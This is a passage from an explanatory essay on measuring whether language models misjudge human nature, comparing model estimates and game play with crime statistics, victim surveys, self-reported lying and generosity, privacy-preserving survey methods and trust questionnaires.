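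GPT-4 was no more accurate about experiments published before 2021, when its training text ended, than about later ones, so it does not seem to have been repeating published results. The errors also persisted when the researchers looked only at English-speaking countries.

The journal version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), has 106 sets of instructions and adds GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4o also overestimated altruism and underestimated self-interest. Both models are now old, so their errors may not carry over to current ones. The benchmark is public, so anyone could test a newer model on it, but recent studies have mostly had models play the games rather than predict how people play them.

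### When the model is the player

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, almost always gave nothing as dictator. The recipient can't respond, so a dictator doesn't need to predict anything about them, and the choice doesn't show whether the model's expectations of people are cynical.

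The ultimatum game does involve a prediction. One player, the proposer, offers a share of the money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Human proposers offer around 40 per cent on average, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. A proposer who wants as much money as possible has to maximise

expected payoff = (sum − offer) × probability that the responder accepts

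Models with different views of people can make the same offer, so the offer alone doesn't show which view a model holds. Suppose a model has 100 pounds to divide and estimates that people always accept 50 pounds but accept 20 pounds only half the time. Its expected payoff is 50 pounds if it offers 50 and 40 pounds if it offers 20, so pure self-interest favours the equal split. A model trained to be fair might also offer 50 pounds, even if it estimates that people would accept anything.

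Offers depend heavily on details that have nothing to do with human nature. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, had six models play as proposer or advise a human proposer. Average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for the smaller of Meta's two Llama models. The larger Llama offered about 92 per cent when it played for itself against another AI with ten dollars at stake. Its offers were about 72 points lower when it advised a human. Whether the responder was a human or an AI changed offers by less than 2 points on average. Switching the larger Llama from player to adviser changed whose interests it was told to serve, but can hardly have changed its view of people that much.

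Other models did treat human responders differently. DeepSeek's offers were 27 points higher when the responder was human, and those of Google's Gemma were 24 points lower. DeepSeek's increase could reflect either an expectation that people reject low offers or more consideration for people than for machines. Asking the model directly which offers people would reject would help distinguish these explanations.

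Polachek and colleagues came closer to such a question by adding a sentence that told the models to imitate human behaviour. Most models then offered more, though GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among those that did not. Many had already been offering more than the human players. The researchers attributed the increase to the wording of the prompt rather than to knowledge of how people behave. Their human data came from villagers in north-east India, in an experiment whose instructions were designed to encourage low offers. A model could therefore offer more than these villagers and still match proposers elsewhere reasonably well.

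### Expecting people to be too rational

A model can also make people look selfish by predicting that they calculate better than they do. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared models' predictions with a large set of human choices between gambles. The predictions were closer than the real choices to expected value theory, in which people pick the option that pays most on average. Suppose people can have 14 pounds for certain or an even chance of 30 pounds. The gamble is worth 15 pounds on average, so the theory predicts that everyone will take it. If a model predicts that 90 per cent of people will gamble and only 60 per cent do, its prediction is wrong but not cynical.

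In a game about money, the assumption that people reliably maximise their own earnings could be mistaken for a low opinion of them. A model that makes this assumption will predict that every dictator keeps everything and that everyone in the die-roll task reports a six. Its signed error for giving would be about −28 points against Engel's average. Rationality alone doesn't imply these predictions, since a perfectly rational person may care about others and give half. The predictions also require assuming that people want only money, which is hard to distinguish from motive cynicism in these games.

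DeepSeek-R1's play in the ultimatum game is an example of this ambiguity. Its most common offer was one rupee, and its written reasoning was about how little it could offer without being rejected. Polachek and colleagues compare its play to that of a purely self-interested proposer facing an equally self-interested responder. If the offer reflects what DeepSeek-R1 expected of people, the model underestimated their willingness to lose money to punish unfairness, which is a mistake about how people behave but not obviously an unflattering view of them.

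Overestimating people's rationality doesn't always go with overestimating their selfishness. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions made people too rational about gambles, but the same model's predictions for the dictator games overestimated altruism.

A different kind of game could separate the two explanations. Suppose people can pay one pound to destroy five pounds of a stranger's money, with nothing to gain. A model that expects people to maximise their earnings will predict that nobody pays, which is too favourable a view of people if some do. A model that expects malice will predict that too many pay. The dictator game can't separate the two explanations because both models would predict too little giving.

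## Crime records and victim surveys

Researchers are not allowed to stage assaults, so the evidence on serious harm comes mostly from counts of past crimes. Police record the offences they learn of. In victim surveys, interviewers ask a random sample of people whether anyone has recently attacked or stolen from them, including incidents they never reported to the police. Criminologists call the offences missing from official records the dark figure. Comparing the two counts gives a rough idea of its size.

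### How far the two counts differ

In the United States, the FBI collects the police figures, and the Census Bureau carries out the interviews for the National Crime Victimization Survey. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the two sources' rates for serious violence, meaning rape and sexual assault, robbery, and aggravated assault (roughly, assault with a weapon or serious injury).

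| Serious violence in the United States, 2024 | Crimes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| All crimes that victims described to interviewers | 8.9 |
| Those the police knew about, according to the victims | 5.3 |
| Crimes in police figures | 3.7 |

Victims said the police never learned of four in ten of these crimes. The gap between the rate of 5.3 that victims said the police knew about and the 3.7 that the police recorded is harder to explain. Officers may have recorded some incidents as lesser offences or not at all, and some victims may be wrong about whether anybody called the police. The police figures also include murder and crimes against young children, which the survey leaves out, but that should make the police rate higher. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 5.3 figure runs from 4.14 to 6.55. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024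 National Violent Crime Statistics*, found that these two rates were close in most years between 2000 and 2019.

Suppose a model estimates 6 serious violent crimes per 1,000 people. Its signed error is −2.3 per 1,000 against the police figures, which makes the estimate too harsh on Americans, but +2.9 against the survey, which makes it too generous.

The survey's estimate also depends on how its questions are asked. In 2024, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which sponsors the survey, gave part of the sample a new questionnaire and the rest the old one. The old version produced a rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people, including minor assaults. The new one produced 28.7 for the same year, according to Truman and Tapp (2026) in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. The new questions are shorter and more specific, to help people remember incidents, as The Good Men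 Project reported in *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows*. Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the increase was generally larger for the kinds of crime that people often fail to report. A model that had learned the old rate would seem too favourable by about 5 crimes per 1,000 people when measured against the new one, even though people's behaviour was the same.

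Many people also decline to take part. In 2025, only 53 per cent of eligible American households completed interviews. If people with violent partners or chaotic lives are harder to reach, the survey will miss some of the worst cases.

Victim surveys and police records measure property crime in different units, so their rates can't be compared directly. In 2024, victims described 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households and said the police knew about 29.8 of them. The police rate was 17.9 per 1,000 people. Truman and Tapp's population figures imply a little over two people aged 12 or older in each household, so the police rate is equivalent to at least 38 per 1,000 households. This is higher than the 29.8 that victims said the police knew about, probably because police also count thefts from shops and other businesses.

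### How law, policing and reporting shape the count

Crime records in England and Wales depend heavily on who tells the police and what the police write down. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, estimates from its victim survey that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. The public reported 348,944 directly to the national fraud service, equal to about 8 per cent of that estimate. Two industry bodies passed on many more cases from their members.

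For violence, however, the police recorded more offences (about 1.34 million) than the survey estimated (939,000 incidents). A dark figure can't be negative, so the two sources must be counting different things. The survey covers only people aged 16 and over in private households, and victims of domestic violence may not disclose it to an interviewer. A separate section lets people enter their answers privately. In the year to March 2026, 9.6 per cent of respondents to that section had experienced domestic abuse, which includes more than physical violence, in the previous 12 months.

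Police totals can also rise while crime falls. Forces in England and Wales recorded 4.2 million crimes in 2014/15 and 6.6 million in the year to June 2025, according to LBC, a British broadcaster. The ONS attributes the rise largely to better recording, and its survey shows violence down 36 per cent over about the same decade. A model that relied on the police totals without allowing for better recording would describe the English and Welsh as having become far more criminal.

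When the rules for recording crime change, the same act can be counted as a different crime. In April 2025, officials made clear to police forces that a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery. Recorded robberies of business property rose by 67 per cent over the following year or so, and some of them would previously have been recorded as shoplifting. Changes in the law also affect the records. Sweden's crime register, for example, includes convictions for using illegal drugs only from 1988.

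### From crimes to the people who commit them

A rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people a year measures how often crimes happen, not how many people are violent or were victims. In 2024, 1.45 per cent of Americans aged 12 or older (14.5 per 1,000) were victims of violence, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, so the average victim suffered 1.6 violent crimes that year.

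Getting from crimes to offenders requires two more numbers:

offenders per 1,000 people = crimes per 1,000 people × offenders per crime ÷ crimes per offender

There would be about 8 offenders per 1,000 people if every attacker acted alone and committed three of these crimes a year, and about 47 if attackers always worked in pairs and each committed only one. The survey doesn't show which estimate is closer, because victims seldom know what else their attackers did that year.

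The share also depends on the period. Suppose 1 per cent of adults commit a violent crime each year. If they are the same people every year, 1 per cent will have done so after 40 years. If each year's offenders are a fresh random draw, the share is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^40 ≈ 0.33

or a third of all adults. To find out which is nearer the truth, researchers have to follow the same people for decades.

Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions*, used Swedish registers to study all 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 who were living there at age 15. The group had 234,383 convictions for violence from 1973 to 2004, and 3.9 per cent of its members had at least one. If each conviction had belonged to a different person, that share would have been 9.8 per cent.

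Most of those people had only one or two convictions. The 24,342 who had three or more were 1.0 per cent of the population and accounted for 63.2 per cent of the convictions. Of these, 2,812 people, about one in 850 of the population, had 11 or more and accounted for a fifth of the total. The likelihood of another conviction rose with each one, from 44 per cent after the first to 68 per cent after the third.

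Men made up 89 per cent of the people with a violent conviction. If about half the population was male, roughly 7 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women had one.

The study counted convictions, and many violent acts never lead to one. It also left out sexual offences and immigrants to Sweden, but it counted threats and arson as violence. The youngest people in the study were only 24 when it ended.

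Missing convictions distort the measured share of people who have ever been violent much more than the measured concentration of violence among a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a group of 100 commits 30 assaults, ten others commit one each, and every assault has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a conviction. The frequent attacker will almost certainly be convicted, but on average only one of the other ten will be. The register will then show about 2 violent people instead of 11. But the frequent attacker's expected share of the convictions is still three quarters, the same as their share of the assaults.

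Falk and colleagues acknowledge the dark figure, the crimes missing from official records. They argue that different sources of information change the base rates but not how strongly violence is associated with things such as drug use. That is a reasonable defence of a study about risk factors, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the base rate itself as a reference value for a model.

### A year and a lifetime

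The new American questionnaire gave a rate of 7.4 serious violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2025. Victims of all types of violence suffered an average of 1.6 violent crimes each in 2024. If the same average applies to serious violence, about 4.6 people in 1,000 were victims of it in 2025. More than 99 in 100 Americans therefore suffered no serious violence that year, and it is fair to call such violence rare.

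Now suppose the risk stays the same for 60 years, from age 12 to 72, and falls on everybody equally. The chance of suffering serious violence at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0046)^60 ≈ 0.24

so nearly a quarter of people will be victims. It is also fair, then, to say that serious violence harms many people over a lifetime.

The lifetime figure is rough. Some people face a higher risk of violence than others, so there are more repeat victims and fewer victims overall than if everyone faced the same risk. If all the violence happened to the same tenth of the population, only about 9 per cent of people would ever be victims. Rates also change. The survey's estimate of violence in England and Wales has fallen by 79 per cent since 1995, so people who were young in the 1990s faced a greater risk than this year's figures suggest.

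Even if a quarter of people are victims, far fewer may be offenders. At the 2025 rate, 100 people would suffer about 44 serious violent crimes in total over 60 years. If each offender acted alone and committed ten such crimes in a lifetime (again an invented figure), between four and five people in 100 would account for all of them. An answer of "about a quarter" would reflect a dark view of human nature if a model were asked how many people ever commit serious violence, but not if it were asked how many ever suffer it.

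### What crime figures leave out

Much cruelty is legal, and crime figures do not count it. A person can usually abandon a friend who has fallen ill, or tell a lonely colleague that nobody likes him, without breaking any law.

A survey also can't uncover a crime that the victim hasn't noticed. If a financial adviser takes a little from a pensioner's savings every year, the pensioner may honestly tell the interviewer that nobody has defrauded her. The difference between survey and police figures therefore understates how much fraud goes unrecorded. Murder can go unnoticed too. The English and Welsh homicide figures for 2003 include 173 victims of Harold Shipman, a family doctor whose patients' deaths had long been thought natural.

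Wrongdoing by firms and states is especially easy to miss. A company that hides a product's dangers may harm thousands of people who never learn the cause, and household surveys aren't designed to find these victims. When officials break the law, their colleagues may be responsible for recording it. Ninety-six people who died in a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989 were added to the homicide figures only in April 2016, after an inquest jury found that they had been unlawfully killed.

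Crime figures also leave out all good conduct. Police do not record the neighbour who collects an old man's prescriptions or the witness who comforts a victim until the ambulance arrives. A signed error based on crime figures treats "good conduct" as simply not committing the crime. A model could correctly estimate that 96 per cent of a population has no violent conviction and still predict that none of them would help a stranger, or attribute their restraint only to fear of prison.

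### What a model's answer about crime can show

No published study appears to have asked language models how common crime is and compared their answers with official figures. The closest, *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024), compared the gender of offenders in crime scenarios written by models with FBI data. OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the data by 2.6 per cent for drug offences but by more than 35 per cent for murder. Claude 3 Opus differed by 55 to 80 per cent for fraud, murder and robbery. The comparison covers only offenders' gender, so a model could match the FBI data exactly and still overestimate the murder rate tenfold.

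Asking a model about crime rates would raise the same problem as the lost wallets, because the model might just reproduce published figures. It could correctly report that American police recorded 3.7 serious violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2024 and still give cynical answers about people whenever it has no statistic to draw on.

An uninformed model is also likely to guess too high, because few people commit any given serious crime in a year. This can make it look cynical unless the test includes equally rare good acts. A guess of 5 per cent where the truth is 0.5 per cent has a signed error of only −4.5 points, but it is ten times the true rate. For acts this rare, researchers should report the ratio as well as the difference.

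One could instead ask what share of people ever commit a serious assault. No official table gives this figure, but crime records set rough limits on it. Among the Swedes studied by Falk and colleagues, 3.9 per cent had convictions for violent crime, so a model's estimate that 2 per cent had ever committed one would almost certainly be too favourable. An estimate of 10 per cent might be right, because many assaults never reach a court. For Americans, an estimate of 80 per cent would be hard to defend. At the 2025 rate, 100 people would suffer about 44 serious violent crimes in 60 years, so 80 offenders would require an average of nearly two attackers per crime, even if none of them offended twice.

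## What people report about their own conduct

Police records and victim surveys seldom show how many people commit an offence, and they leave out almost all good conduct. Researchers can ask people about their own offences and good conduct. Respondents know about lies and kindnesses that nobody else noticed, though they may not want to admit all of their lies.

### A week of lies

In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked 77 American college students and 70 people from the local community to write down every lie they told for a week. A lie was any attempt to mislead someone, even by a gesture or an omission. The only lie participants could leave out was saying "fine" when someone asked how they were.

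The students reported 1.96 lies a day, or about one lie in every three social interactions. The community members reported 0.97 a day, or about one in every five. Only one student and six community members reported no lies during the week. A model's claim that nearly everybody lies in a given week is therefore right, at least about these two groups.

Most of the lies were small. Participants rated them a little above 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 9 (serious). About a quarter of the lies involved pretending to feel more positively than they did, as when somebody told a friend that her muffins were the best ever. Participants reported about twice as many self-serving lies as lies that served somebody else, but the self-serving lies more often protected the liar's feelings or image than brought the liar money or convenience. Lies meant to annoy or hurt made up 0.8 per cent of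 the students' total and 2.4 per cent of the community members'. "People lie every day" is a fair summary of these diaries, but it would be cynical if "lie" meant fraud.

The researchers tried to make lies easy to admit. Participants used numbers instead of names and could write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie. At the end, they estimated that they had recorded around nine in ten of their lies. Correcting for this would raise the students' rate only to about 2.2 lies a day, but that correction also relies on self-report. DePaulo and colleagues suspect that the true number was higher, and that if the records were biased, serious and selfish lies were the most likely to be missing. Both groups also said, on average, that they lied less than other people their age.

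### A few people tell many of the lies

One student recorded 46 lies in the week, while half the students recorded 11 or fewer. Serota et al. (2010) found a more uneven pattern when they asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The mean was 1.65, but 60 per cent of the adults reported none, and about 5 per cent told almost half of the lies.

An invented group of 100 people shows how this can happen:

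| Number of people | Lies each person told that day | Lies in total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |

The group told 160 lies, a mean of 1.6 per person. The median is zero because more than half the group told none, and five people told half of all the lies. "People lie a lot" describes the mean reasonably well but is a poor description of the typical person, who didn't lie that day. Suppose a model has learned the mean and estimates from it that 80 people in 100 lie on a given day. That leaves 20 honest people when the true figure is 60, a signed error of −40 points.

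As with violent crime, figures on lying over a short period can't show whether the same few people are responsible each time. Serota and colleagues (2021) had 632 people report their lies for 91 days. About three quarters consistently told few lies. Stable differences between people accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the number of lies, and day-to-day changes within the same person accounted for the rest. So some people are prolific liars, but people who usually lie little also lie more on some days.

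This also helps reconcile the survey with the diaries. If everybody had a 40 per cent chance of lying on any given day, independently of the other days, the share who lied at least once in a week would be

1 − (1 − 0.4)^7 ≈ 0.97

In the diaries, it was 99 per cent of the students and 91 per cent of the community members.

Students are a poor guide to adults in general because lying peaks in the teens and then declines gradually with age, according to the research that Serota and his co-authors review. A high count of lies also doesn't necessarily mean bad character. In *Who Lies?*, Kashy and DePaulo (1996) used the same diaries and found that people who told more lies were more manipulative but also more sociable, and sociable people have more conversations in which to lie.

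### Helping, giving and volunteering

The largest set of self-reports about good conduct comes from the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people in each country in a typical year. It asks whether they have helped a stranger, given money to charity or volunteered in the past month. World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the 2025 edition, and Gallup's *Global Generosity* both give worldwide results for 2024:

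| In the past month | World Happiness Report (%) | Gallup (%) | Lowest country, Gallup (%) | Highest country, Gallup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a stranger | 58.8 | 56 | 21 (Japan) | 87 (Liberia, Venezuela) |
| Gave money | 31.7 | 33 | 3 (Morocco) | 89 (Indonesia) |
| Volunteered | 22.9 | 26 | 4 (Egypt) | 65 (Indonesia) |

The two sources' world figures differ slightly, possibly because they combine the countries differently. In the World Happiness Report's analysis, 70.0 per cent of people reported doing at least one of the three things, compared with 63 per cent in 2017–19. These answers conflict with the assumption that most people do nothing for others outside their own circle.

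The answers depend on more than how kind people are. Switzerland, which came first in the wallet experiment, ranks 137th of 147 countries for helping strangers. The World Happiness Report suggests that a similar contrast in Finland may arise because good public services leave fewer strangers in need of help. Where charities are weak, as in Liberia and Sierra Leone, people may help strangers directly instead of donating. A model could therefore correctly estimate that few Swiss people helped a stranger last month but wrongly conclude that few would help a stranger who needed it.

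Reported figures also depend on the question's wording and the period it covers. In the Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026), 61 per cent of people worldwide had donated in the previous year. That is nearly twice Gallup's 33 per cent, but the foundation's question covered a year instead of a month, and included religious giving and gifts made directly to people in need. If a model estimates that half the world's adults "give to charity", its signed error is +17 points against Gallup's figure and −11 against the foundation's.

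### Asking without learning the answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to describe oneself as better than one is. A person who has padded an expense claim may deny it to an interviewer, and someone who only meant to volunteer may claim to have volunteered. Anonymous questionnaires reduce the embarrassment, but respondents may still worry that someone could trace their answers. Two methods address this by letting researchers estimate how common a behavior is in a group without learning what any one person did.

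Suppose 200 of a firm's 1,000 employees have padded an expense claim, but only 120 of them admit it when a survey asks them directly. The survey result is then 12 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

In randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance decides how people answer. In one common version, each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they have done, and those who get tails answer truthfully. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the coin came up heads. On average, 500 employees get heads and say "yes". Of the 500 who get tails, 20 per cent have padded a claim, so another 100 say "yes". The researcher counts 600 and works backwards:

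share who padded a claim = (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.20

Only a third of the people who said "yes" have actually padded a claim, so a "yes" doesn't expose anyone. But the method fails if people don't follow the rules. Some innocent employees who get heads may be unwilling to say "yes" to something they haven't done. If 50 of them say "no", the number of "yes" answers falls to 550 and the estimate to 10 per cent, which is less accurate than the result of asking directly.

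A list experiment needs no coin. The researcher divides the employees at random into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same four plus "I have padded an expense claim". If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second's is 2.3, the extra statement must account for the difference:

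2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2, or 20 per cent

The method works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others. It also doesn't hide the answer of anyone for whom all five statements are true, so researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all apply to one person.

Both methods protect privacy but make the estimates less precise. With 1,000 people answering a direct question truthfully, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way. With the same number of people, it is about 6 points for randomised response and about 12 for the list experiment, if the number of true statements in the list experiment typically varies by about one from person to person. A list experiment estimate of 20 per cent would therefore be compatible with anything from 8 to 32 per cent.

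### Checking answers against records

These methods should bring out more admissions, but some people may still not admit what they did. To find out how many, researchers need to question people whose conduct they already know. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2000), in *A Comparison of Randomized Response, Computer-Assisted Self-Interview, and Face-to-Face Direct Questioning*, interviewed people whom the authorities had identified as having committed benefit fraud. The interviewers didn't know about the fraud, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers knew about it.

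Between 19 and 49 per cent admitted fraud, depending on the method, whereas 100 per cent would have done so if everyone had answered truthfully. The two versions of randomised response drew more admissions than direct questions, whether an interviewer or a computer asked them, but even the best method missed about half of the cases. If other people concealed fraud to the same extent, a survey in which 5 per cent admitted it would imply a true rate of somewhere between 10 and 26 per cent. That assumption is doubtful, because people who have already been in trouble over their benefits may be unusually wary, and some may not have thought of what they did as fraud.

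For good acts, blood donation allows a rougher check, against a national total instead of individual records. In a December 2025 Gallup poll, 17 per cent of American adults, equivalent to about 45 million people, said they had given blood in the past 12 months. But the US government's National Blood Collection and Utilization Survey counted only about 12 million units of whole blood and red cells collected in 2021. Unless collections have risen sharply since then, fewer than 5 per cent of adults can have given blood in a year, even if nobody gave twice. Some respondents may have been thinking of plasma, which the total leaves out, but it would take more than 30 million plasma donors to close the gap.

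Vanity may not be the only cause of this overreporting. People often remember an event as more recent than it was, so they may report a donation from two years ago as one made in the past 12 months. People who agree to answer a pollster's questions may also be more public-spirited than those who refuse. Either effect would make the reported share too high.

### How flattering answers make an accurate model look cynical

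When an act is shameful or admirable enough for people to care how it looks, they usually understate the bad and overstate the good, so self-reports tend to make them seem better than they are. Self-reports of small lies may be fairly accurate, because people hardly mind admitting them. Some errors also make people seem worse than they are. A teenager may boast of a theft that never happened, and a busy person may forget having helped a stranger with a pram.

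A reference value taken from such answers is therefore too high, and an accurate model's estimate falls below it. In the expense claims example, 80 per cent of the employees are honest, but the direct survey gives 88. Against the survey, a model that correctly estimates 80 has a signed error of −8 points, while one that estimates 88 has an error of zero even though it overestimates the employees' honesty. For blood donation, a model that estimates 4 per cent would be 13 points below Gallup's figure but probably close to the truth.

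Adding more questions doesn't correct for errors in self-reports, because most of those errors make people look better than they are. An accurate model could predict less good behavior than people report on 18 of 20 questions about charity, honesty and fidelity. That would look like strong evidence that the model was biased, even though the bias was in people's answers.

Researchers could ask the model separately how many American adults say they gave blood in the past year and how many did. A model that answers 17 per cent to the first question and 4 per cent to the second has allowed for people's tendency to exaggerate their own good conduct. If it answers 4 per cent to both, it has underestimated how many people say they gave blood, but not how many did.

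## Opinion surveys about human nature

Pollsters and psychologists also ask people what they think of other people, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. They can then compare a model's answers with those of a large human sample. But the human answers are opinions about people, and may be as mistaken as the model's.

### The trust question

The best-known question is whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. Social scientists call the first answer generalised trust. In the United States, 46 per cent of adults chose that answer in 1972 and 34 per cent in 2018, according to the Pew Research Center's analysis of the General Social Survey.

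The two answers are compatible. Someone may think most people are honest and still be careful, like the lender described earlier, for whom a few defaults would outweigh many repayments. The question also doesn't specify what people are to be trusted with. Judging by Cohn and colleagues' experiment, "most people can be trusted" would be false for wallets without money and barely true for wallets with money.

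A two-way survey question can make a model appear too distrustful if researchers record only its most likely answer. Suppose a model gives "most people can be trusted" a probability of 34 per cent, exactly the share of Americans who choose that answer. Its most likely answer would be "be very careful" every time, so researchers would record 0 per cent for trust and conclude that the model trusts people far less than Americans do. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this error.

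### Statements about people and about the world

Questionnaires with many statements allow finer distinctions. The American psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman published one, the Philosophies of Human Nature Scale, in 1964. It has 84 statements, 14 for each of six components. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from −3 to +3, so a component score can range from −42 to +42.

Two of the scale's six components, trustworthiness and altruism, come close to the two kinds of cynicism. UBC Sauder's *Philosophy of Human Nature*, a reference page on the scale, defines trustworthiness as how far people are seen as moral, honest and reliable, which is mostly a matter of conduct. Altruism covers unselfishness and "sincere sympathy", which are largely matters of motive. Independence is the ability to keep one's convictions under pressure to conform, and a fourth component deals with willpower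 and rationality. The last two, complexity and variability, concern how hard people are to understand and how much they differ. Someone who thinks people are simple and much alike doesn't necessarily think badly of them, so a total over all six components would be a poor measure of cynicism.

Some of Wrightsman's statements have a true answer, at least for a given population. One is that most students would tell an instructor who had mistakenly given them too many marks. A researcher could deliberately give students too many marks and count how many report it. It would be much harder to count how many people feel sincere sympathy.

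The Primals Inventory measures beliefs about the world more than about people. In its short version, the PI-18, respondents rate 18 statements on a six-point scale scored from 0 to 5. The answers produce scores for four beliefs: that the world is safe, that it is enticing (full of things worth exploring), that it is alive (events have a purpose), and, as an overall judgement, that it is good.

None of the 18 statements mentions people. The closest is one of the six on safety, that the world is "cut-throat and competitive" rather than cooperative. Another of the six is that most things and situations are harmless. A person might reject that one because of earthquakes and infections and still think very well of other people.

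### How people misjudge one another

Surveys of what people think of one another can't reliably replace observing what they do, because those opinions can be inaccurate on average. The World Happiness Report concludes that people are too pessimistic about the kindness of their communities, because lost wallets are returned much more often than people expect. According to press coverage of the 2025 edition, the actual rate is about twice the expected one.

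The expected and actual return rates are not closely comparable. The expected rates come from the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll, in which respondents judged how likely they were to get a lost wallet back if a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer found it. The actual rates come from experiments with dropped wallets. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, the "finder" was an employee at a counter, and the experiment took place in cities, while the poll's results are national averages. The difference in dates probably matters least, since Cohn and colleagues also published their results in 2019.

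Polls like this also usually offer answers in words, such as "very likely", and report the share of respondents who choose each one, rather than the probability respondents have in mind. Suppose everyone in a town thinks a stranger would return a wallet 60 times in 100, and calls that "somewhat likely". If analysts count only the "very likely" answers, they will put expected return at zero, although the residents forecast 60 per cent.

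The forecasters in Cohn and colleagues' study allow a fairer comparison because they predicted percentages for the experiment itself. The public's forecasts were too high for the empty wallet and too low for the one with the most money, which doesn't fit a general rule that people expect half the honesty they would find. The World Happiness Report has firmer evidence about differences between countries. Expected returns significantly predict actual returns, and the Nordic countries rank near the top for both. People's answers therefore help show which countries are more honest, even if they are a poor guide to how honest any one country is.

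People also misjudge how morality changes over time. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and that people have believed this for at least 70 years. They then looked at surveys that asked people in different years about the morality of their contemporaries. If morality had been declining, the later answers should have been less favorable, but they were not.

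This is good evidence against a steep decline, though it also relies on opinions. If people came to expect less of one another, they might give a less honest society the same rating as before. The study also concerns change, so it can't show whether people judge current morality too harshly or too kindly.

Opinions about crime can be compared with crime counts. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, at least 60 per cent of American adults said there was more crime in the country than a year earlier, according to a 2024 Pew Research Center summary. Crime fell during most of that period. A model that reproduced the majority answer would match public opinion but get the trend wrong. But a person can be wrong about the trend without overestimating the level. Somebody who thinks burglary rose from 1 to 2 per cent of homes, when it fell from 4 to 3, underestimates burglary in both years.

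### Lower trust in more capable models

*Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature* (Ni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Wrightsman's scale for language models. It reports a "systemic lack of trust in humans" among the models of the time, and a significant negative correlation between a model's intelligence and its trust in humans.

A lack of trust on this scale could mean a score below zero, where unfavourable answers outweigh favourable ones, or a score below the average for the particular people who filled in the questionnaire. Neither score measures how people actually behave.

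Ni and colleagues found that more capable models trust people less, but this correlation doesn't show that cynics are right. A capable model might be less trusting because it knows more about people or because it has absorbed more of what people write about them. Stavrova and Ehlebracht found the opposite correlation among people. Their participants tended to expect cynics to do better on cognitive tasks, but cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic competence. That finding concerns differences between people, so it can't explain why models differ.

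A fall in trust among more capable models could also come from the way questionnaires work. On a scale with as many unfavourable statements as favourable ones, a weak model that agrees with everything scores about zero, and so does one that answers at random. A stronger model answers consistently, so its score can move away from zero. If the stronger models lean slightly towards distrust, trust will appear to fall with capability, even though the weaker models never had a more trusting view. Checking for this would require testing whether the weaker models contradict themselves, for instance by agreeing both that most people are honest and that most people would cheat.

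Ni and colleagues then raised the models' scores with a method called mental loop learning, in which a model works through constructed moral scenarios and revises its values. The method increased trust more than instructions or an assigned persona did. The researchers describe this as improving the model's attitude to human nature, which is correct if the original attitude was too dark. If the original scores were accurate, the training would make the model naive, and it might, for example, reassure a pensioner about a caller who wants her bank details. To find out which is true, one could ask the model for estimates with known answers before and after the training and check whether the errors shrink.

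### Eight models and 5,171 adults

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave the PI-18 to eight models from six laboratories and compared the results with those of 5,171 adults. Each model answered the questionnaire ten times, with every statement in a separate request so that it could not see its earlier answers.

On average, the models scored below the adults on all four beliefs. The gap was largest for the belief that the world is alive and smallest for the belief that it is enticing. Claude Opus 5, however, came close to the human mean on every belief except alive, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it on enticing. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, had the lowest scores for good and safe. This doesn't fit the pattern that Ni and colleagues found, since one of the strongest models gave some of the least gloomy answers and a weak one gave the gloomiest.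 But eight models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and the two questionnaires measure different things.

The largest gap has the least to do with human nature. The statements behind it include "The universe needs me for something important" and "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose." A model that disagrees is sceptical about cosmic purpose, as many cheerful atheists are. That scepticism also affects the overall score for good, because two of the 15 statements that make it up come from the alive scale. Answering those two 3 points lower, the distance from "agree" to "disagree", reduces the overall score by

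(2 × 3) ÷ 15 = 0.4

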